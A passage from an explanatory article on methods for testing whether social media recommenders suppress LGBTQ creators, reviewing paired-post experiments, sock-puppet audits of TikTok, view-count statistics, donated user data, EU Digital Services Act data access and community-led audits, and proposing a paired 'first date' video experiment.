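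Nobody at the company has decided anything about Sam, and a video about chess openings could fail in the same way. At these rates, about 29% of the first viewers would have to be interested for the video to pass.

Hostile viewers can also keep a video from passing. Suppose a quarter of the 900 scroll away at once because they dislike trans people, and a third of the others finish. The number who finish is still 225. If nobody had been hostile and a third of all 900 had finished, the total would have been 360, or 36%, and the video would have passed.

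Ungless and colleagues suggest that the recommender could then stop serving posts by LGBTQ creators because they resemble other people's earlier posts that drew many negative reactions. Some of those reactions may be intended to suppress the posts. *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025) cites research on hostile users who falsely report queer posts to train the recommender against them.

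Some evidence suggests that audiences react differently to LGBTQ videos. In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) matched 3,161 YouTube news videos on LGBTQ subjects with other videos of similar length that the same outlet published at about the same time. The LGBTQ videos got a higher share of dislikes at Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. At Fox News they also got fewer likes, dislikes and comments per view, while the differences in these rates at CNN and MSNBC were probably too small to matter. Some viewers may have disliked the coverage rather than its subject, and the study did not measure how YouTube's recommender responded.

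A platform can avoid the problem by choosing the first viewers better. If it shows Sam's video to people who have finished similar ones, 60% of them finish it and the video passes easily. But if the platform never shows it to anyone else, his audience cannot grow beyond the interested tenth of users. A quarter of the rest would have watched to the end, and they might include parents of trans teenagers who had never thought to look for videos on the subject.

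None of this is demotion by Leerssen's definition, but it could still be disparate impact. A good test should therefore look for a gap in views and help show whether the company penalised the videos or viewers' reactions caused the gap.

### The available tests

| Test | What it can show | How it most often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paired posts, two versions of a video that differ in one respect | Whether that difference changed the number of views | Views vary so much by luck that a few pairs prove little |
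| Sock puppets | What the feed shows to a viewer with a known history | The fake viewers behave unlike real ones, or the platform detects them |
| View counts adjusted for audience and engagement | Whether one group's videos get fewer views than similar videos | The groups differ in some other way, or researchers count the same evidence many times |
| Data donated by users | What real people saw | The volunteers are not typical, and nobody controlled what they did |
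| Platform data | Whom the recommender chose, and whether the company lowered a score | The company controls the data and may not release what matters |

### Posting nearly the same video twice

In 2022 a non-profit media lab called Accelerate Change had TikTok influencers post pairs of videos about voting. In one version they said words such as "midterms" aloud, and in the other they held up the same words on handwritten signs. Tubefilter (2022) reports that the ten pairs got about 370,000 views in total, with the spoken versions getting 65% fewer than the versions with signs.

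Those figures work out to about 96,000 views for the spoken versions and 274,000 for the signs. One video that happened to spread could account for most of that gap. Luck would be a poor explanation if the signs had more views in all ten pairs, but the press reports give only the totals.

TikTok objected that the influencers had posted the two versions at different times and on different days, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Claim TikTok’s Suppressing Get Out The Vote Efforts*. The lab's president, Peter Murray, replied that his team had randomised the posting. Randomising was the right precaution, but with ten pairs the better times could still have gone mostly to one version. The handwritten signs are a bigger problem because viewers may stop to read them, so the two versions differed in more than whether TikTok's software could detect the word in the audio. The title tests on YouTube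 were cleaner because the software made a yes-or-no decision before anybody watched.

Some women on LinkedIn instead tried changing who the author appeared to be. The Independent reports that Megan Cornish, a communications strategist, got 399% more views after changing her gender on the site for a week. She had also used ChatGPT to rewrite her profile, so the increase may have come from the gender change, the rewrite, or chance.

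LinkedIn said that it does not use demographic information to decide who sees a post, according to The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*. That could be true even if its software favours a style of writing more common among men. Similarly, a feed could disadvantage gay creators without any record of who is gay.

### Sending in fake viewers

The largest recent test of TikTok's feed used sock puppet accounts. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared what TikTok recommended to accounts with Republican viewing histories and to accounts with Democratic ones.

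Each week from April to November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account first played up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one political party, then spent six days playing whatever the For You feed served. The researchers matched the two parties' channels by followers and likes. They wiped every phone before reusing it.

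The accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos. Accounts with a Republican history got about 11.5% more videos favouring their own side than accounts with a Democratic history did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more videos from the other side, most of them attacking Democrats.

To test whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular, the researchers built 48 models of what the feed would have looked like if likes, comments, shares and follower counts had driven the difference. The actual skew was substantially larger than every model predicted. This is good evidence that popularity alone did not produce the skew, but it isn't evidence of intent. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' own account of the work on Springer Nature Communities, accepts that the skew could have emerged from the way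 the recommender responded to the videos available.

A similar study could compare accounts that had watched LGBTQ videos with accounts that had watched other videos, such as those by straight couples, and count how often each feed recommended more videos of the same kind. Adjusting for engagement would need care because it would remove the effect of any hostile viewers who had lowered engagement on LGBTQ videos. A gap that remained after the adjustment would suggest that the platform was holding those videos back, but LGBTQ creators could have lost viewers even if no gap remained. It would therefore be worth reporting the results with and without the adjustment.

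Any difference between the two sets of videos could also skew the results of such a study. In the *Nature* study, the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders, who may make duller videos. The test accounts were also new, so the results may not apply to people who have used TikTok for years.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) points out that sock puppets don't need a platform's cooperation, but most platforms forbid them, and some recommenders may detect them and behave differently. The *Nature* team could use only 323 of the 567 runs it attempted, because phones lost their connections or TikTok flagged accounts as bots. Stronger bot detection ended the work after 11 November 2024.

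The results can also go out of date quickly. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier sock-puppet studies. One of these studies had found that following a creator changed the feed most, but more than three years later, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed its recommender, but the follow button did not seem to work properly on its website, which the fake accounts used. Changing only the measure could also reverse a finding.

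Researchers in one study ran two accounts that behaved identically and recorded how much the two feeds still differed. This precaution would be useful in any LGBTQ study, because without that baseline a researcher might mistake ordinary variation for discrimination.

### Comparing view counts

Sock puppet accounts record which videos a feed shows viewers. Researchers usually estimate how much reach creators lose by comparing view counts, but this method can easily produce dramatic, wrong results.

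For *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Hazem Ibrahim (who also worked on the *Nature* study) and Tewoflos Girmay tracked 67 accounts on opposite sides of arguments about Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, and US immigration enforcement. They recorded each recent video's view count every hour for most of April 2026, collecting 556,946 readings from 2,753 videos. They divided views by followers to compare large accounts with small ones.

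When researchers treated each reading of a video's view count as separate evidence, TikTok seemed to be suppressing anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos. The calculated probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. But a video with 50,000 views at noon will have about 50,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no new evidence. When the researchers reduced each account to a single value, the gap disappeared.

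They then tested both methods by shuffling the political labels among the accounts at random, which removed any real difference between the sides. The hourly method still found a significant gap 95% of the time, while the account-level method found one 4% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

Other differences between the accounts had also made the pro-Palestinian ones look suppressed. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower even if the platform treats everyone alike. The pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic.

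The one difference that remained was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view. Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that a more engaged audience explains the apparent shadowban better than suppression does.

The lack of a gap in views supports that conclusion better than the engagement does. If a platform showed Sam's video only to interested viewers, the share who finished it would rise from 28.5% to 60%, but he would lose most of his potential audience. High engagement per view can therefore indicate a narrow audience as well as an enthusiastic one. Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge that higher engagement alone does not rule out suppression.

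The study could also have missed a moderate effect. The Trump comparison used 31 accounts and the Israel/Palestine comparison used 25. Samples that small can rule out only gaps so large that an account from one side would score higher than an account from the other about three times out of four. The immigration comparison used only 11 accounts, too few to support a conclusion.

Two features of the design would matter even more in a study of LGBTQ creators:

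- Dividing by followers can hide old harm. If a platform had held back a trans creator for years, she would have gained fewer followers, and her views per follower might look normal.
- Comparing two sides of an argument cannot reveal a penalty that applies to both. If TikTok limited every video about trans rights as too controversial, supporters and opponents would lose views together. The comparison group should include ordinary videos about other things.

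### After the American sale

The transfer of TikTok's American business in January 2026 let researchers compare the platform before and after the change. Users soon complained that the new owners were suppressing videos about immigration raids, Jeffrey Epstein and Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), by Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other academics, compared posts on these subjects with posts about recipes and the Oscars.

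Posts on every subject fell almost to zero on 25 January, when TikTok had reported an outage, and mentions of the immigration agency and the Minneapolis shootings recovered within about a day. The drop in posts about recipes is convincing evidence against the broadest complaint, that TikTok's owners were censoring politics, because such censorship should have left those posts unaffected.

Total views are much weaker evidence about whether a platform suppresses some videos on a subject than about whether it suppresses the whole subject. If TikTok had halved the views of one in ten videos about immigration raids, total views for the subject would have fallen by 5%, which normal daily variation could easily hide. Guinaudeau and his co-authors say they cannot rule out shadowbans on small numbers of posts, or on anti-Trump posts in particular, and they could not see individual users' feeds.

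TikTok says its algorithm did not change after the sale. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), Guinaudeau said that outsiders cannot check this, and that subtle changes are nearly impossible to detect without more data from the company. Similarly, a count of videos with LGBTQ hashtags could reveal a blanket ban but would probably miss a modest penalty on some of them.

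### Asking people for their own feeds

European privacy law lets people request a copy of the data a platform holds about them, and some give part of it to researchers. Donated data avoids the artificial behaviour of sock puppets, but the people who volunteer may be unusual. The University of Zurich's *Political content on tiktok* (2025) describes an analysis of feeds from 681 German TikTok users, most of whom said they had voted for the Greens or the Left. Many left-wing videos would be expected in the feeds of such a group.

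TikTok's files contain only links to the videos and the times the user saw them, according to snurb.info, a media researcher's blog. Researchers have to look up each video afterwards, which they can do only if it is still public. A study of moderation would therefore miss many of the most relevant videos, because TikTok had removed them.

The University of Amsterdam is running a study of this kind with LGBTQ people who use Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Volunteers complete a survey and can then donate records of the posts and ads they saw, and of what they liked and wrote. The study's website has no results yet. The records could show, for example, how often LGBTQ users see LGBTQ videos or hostile ones, but not how many other people a creator might have reached.

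### What has anyone tested on LGBTQ videos?

No published audit appears to have measured whether a major platform's feed recommends LGBTQ videos less than comparable ones. The best direct tests were of TikTok's search box and comments, not its feed.

Little (2021), writing for the American media watchdog Media Matters, tested whether TikTok's feed promoted hostility toward LGBTQ people, not whether it held LGBTQ videos back. Little liked an anti-LGBTQ video during Pride Month and kept liking similar ones. The feed soon consisted almost entirely of them. One video celebrating the arrest of LGBTQ people had about 9.4 million views, though the account that posted it had fewer than 55,000 followers.

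This shows that TikTok's recommender would spread such videos and keep supplying them to someone who engaged with them, but it is not evidence that videos by LGBTQ people reached fewer viewers. A feed that follows each person's likes could show one person mostly hateful videos and another mostly drag performances.

### A test using first dates

A paired test could fill much of this gap if it had enough pairs and measured more than views. For example, an actor could film the same one-minute story about a disastrous first date twice, changing only whether the other person is "my boyfriend" or "my girlfriend".

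Each actor records two takes with the same clothes, room, length and caption, mentioning a boyfriend in one and a girlfriend in the other. Half the actors are men and half are women, so each phrase appears as often in a gay version as in a straight one, and a general preference for stories about boyfriends cancels out. Two new accounts in the same country post the takes in the same minute, and a coin toss decides which account gets which take. New accounts have no followers, so a creator's past treatment can't affect the result.

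The main outcome is the number of views a video has received from the For You feed after three days. TikTok's analytics count these separately from views that come through search or the creator's page. The researchers also record what share of viewers finished the video and whether TikTok restricted it.

The test also includes comparison pairs. Some are two takes of the same script, which show how much views vary by luck. Others change something unrelated to sexuality that also appeals to a minority, such as setting the date at a chess tournament instead of a café. If the chess version loses as many viewers as the gay version, the feed may disadvantage niche subjects in general.

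The number of pairs researchers need depends on how much views vary by chance. If two identical takes commonly differed in views by a factor of about three, they would need roughly 140 pairs to be reasonably sure of detecting a 30% loss in views, and 37 to detect a 50% loss. With ten pairs, they could reliably detect only a loss of nearly three-quarters or more. They should repeat the test six months later, because the recommender may have changed.

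The researchers would decide before posting anything how to read the results:

| Result for the gay versions | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Fewer views, but the same share of viewers finish | The platform is penalising them |
| Fewer views, and a smaller share finish | Viewers' reactions explain at least part of the loss |
| Fewer views, but a larger share finish | The feed is confining them to interested viewers |
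| Similar views, with a loss of more than 30% ruled out | Evidence against a bias of that size |

A statistically insignificant result is not enough to meet the condition in the last row, because a tiny study would nearly always fail to find a difference, and a company could then present that result as proof of fairness. If there were no real bias, a study with 140 pairs would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a 30% loss.

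The interpretations in the table are uncertain because the recommender selects who sees each version from the start. It might show the gay take to more sympathetic viewers, keeping its completion rate high even if other people disliked it. The test also leaves out established creators, whose history on the platform could count against them. Testing for bias against trans creators would require separate pairs of videos. For example, an actor who is a trans man could introduce a recipe with "as a trans man" in one take and "as a tall man" in the other.

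### What European law lets researchers see

Company records could settle much of what outside tests leave uncertain. Twitter once kept a random group of users off its ranked feed, which allowed researchers to compare them with everyone else. According to Ibrahim and Girmay, the researchers found that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied. Because Twitter had assigned the feeds at random, differences between the two groups of users could not explain the result.

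Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. One is to ask for material that is already public, such as posts and view counts, which both academics and people at non-profit organisations can do. TikTok supplies public data through a research tool, but *Harnessing big data hindered by bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) found that the tool's view counts were systematically lower than those collected by hand. The tool had transcripts for only about 10% of the videos, and male American creators' videos were more likely to have one. A researcher who searched the transcripts for "gay" would miss most of the videos that used the word.

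Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for platforms' internal data. A national regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves the request, the platform must provide the data. The research must concern a serious risk within the EU, and discrimination can qualify because the law counts harm to fundamental rights as such a risk.

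In the first-date test, the researchers could ask TikTok how many people it showed each take to, what score the recommender gave it, and whether anything later lowered that score. If only the gay takes had their scores lowered, that would be close to proof of a penalty. If the software treated all the takes equally but more people scrolled past the gay ones, that would suggest the viewers caused the difference in reach.

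The law lets a company ask the regulator to amend a data request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The right to data covers only risks in the EU, so it would not apply to TikTok's separate American business. Platforms also cannot hand over data they never recorded, and they usually do not record who is LGBTQ.

The DSA also created a public database of moderation decisions. When a platform restricts a post and gives the user its reasons, it must send a copy of those reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission. Each entry records the kind of restriction, the ground for it and whether software made the decision. Anyone can count how often a platform reports demoting posts as sexual content, and see whether the number jumps after a change in the rules.

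The database entries do not include the post or identify its author, so nobody can use them to check whether a decision was right or whether it affected a trans creator. The database also does not count similar posts that a platform left alone, so it cannot be used to calculate how often platforms act against such posts.

The database's omissions matter more for questions about the feed. If Sam's video stalls because only 28.5% of the first viewers finished it, the platform has made no moderation decision and has nothing to report. If the platform secretly lowered his score and broke the law by not telling him, the database would probably have no entry for that either.

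### Letting LGBTQ people choose the questions

Someone still has to decide which videos to compare, and researchers who don't know a community may choose badly. In a community-based audit, Pranav and colleagues put queer people in charge of looking for problems. At a 90-minute workshop at an AI conference, 16 participants worked in four groups, none of which examined a video feed. One group discussed the image filters described earlier, and the others considered a therapy chatbot for queer young people, a chatbot funded by personalised advertising, and the work of people who label hateful posts to train filters.

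All four groups traced harms to decisions that developers make before they train a model, such as what problem to solve and whose data to collect. This suggests that an audit of a finished system could miss the origin of a fault. But every group had worked through the same stages of development on the same worksheet, and Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the groups agreed.

They also did not give the same systems to ordinary technical auditors, so they cannot show that the workshop found anything those auditors would have missed. Nobody recorded the participants' demographic details, and all of them had backgrounds in AI. A drag performer who has never worked with software might have raised quite different concerns.

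A workshop like this can establish which harms a group of queer people consider likely and serious, and it can produce claims specific enough to test. For example, the group that discussed labelling thought that workers unfamiliar with queer culture would mark drag performances and queer health advice as harmful while approving the straight equivalents. But workshops can't show whether a particular platform does this, or how often, because the participants examine descriptions of imaginary systems.

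*Empire Amplifier* (2026) went further and tested a community's suspicion. Caregivers in Kyrgyzstan worried that YouTube was steering their children away from Kyrgyz videos, so the researchers measured what proportion of recommended videos were in Kyrgyz, Russian, English or another language. They used sock puppets to collect the recommendations so they didn't have to monitor real children.

LGBTQ creators could do the same with a feed by naming the kinds of video they think it holds back, choosing the straight or cisgender counterparts they would accept as a fair comparison, and agreeing on both before anyone posts a clip. It would then be harder for them to dismiss a result that showed no bias, and harder for the platform to object that the researchers had picked the pairs to get the result they wanted.
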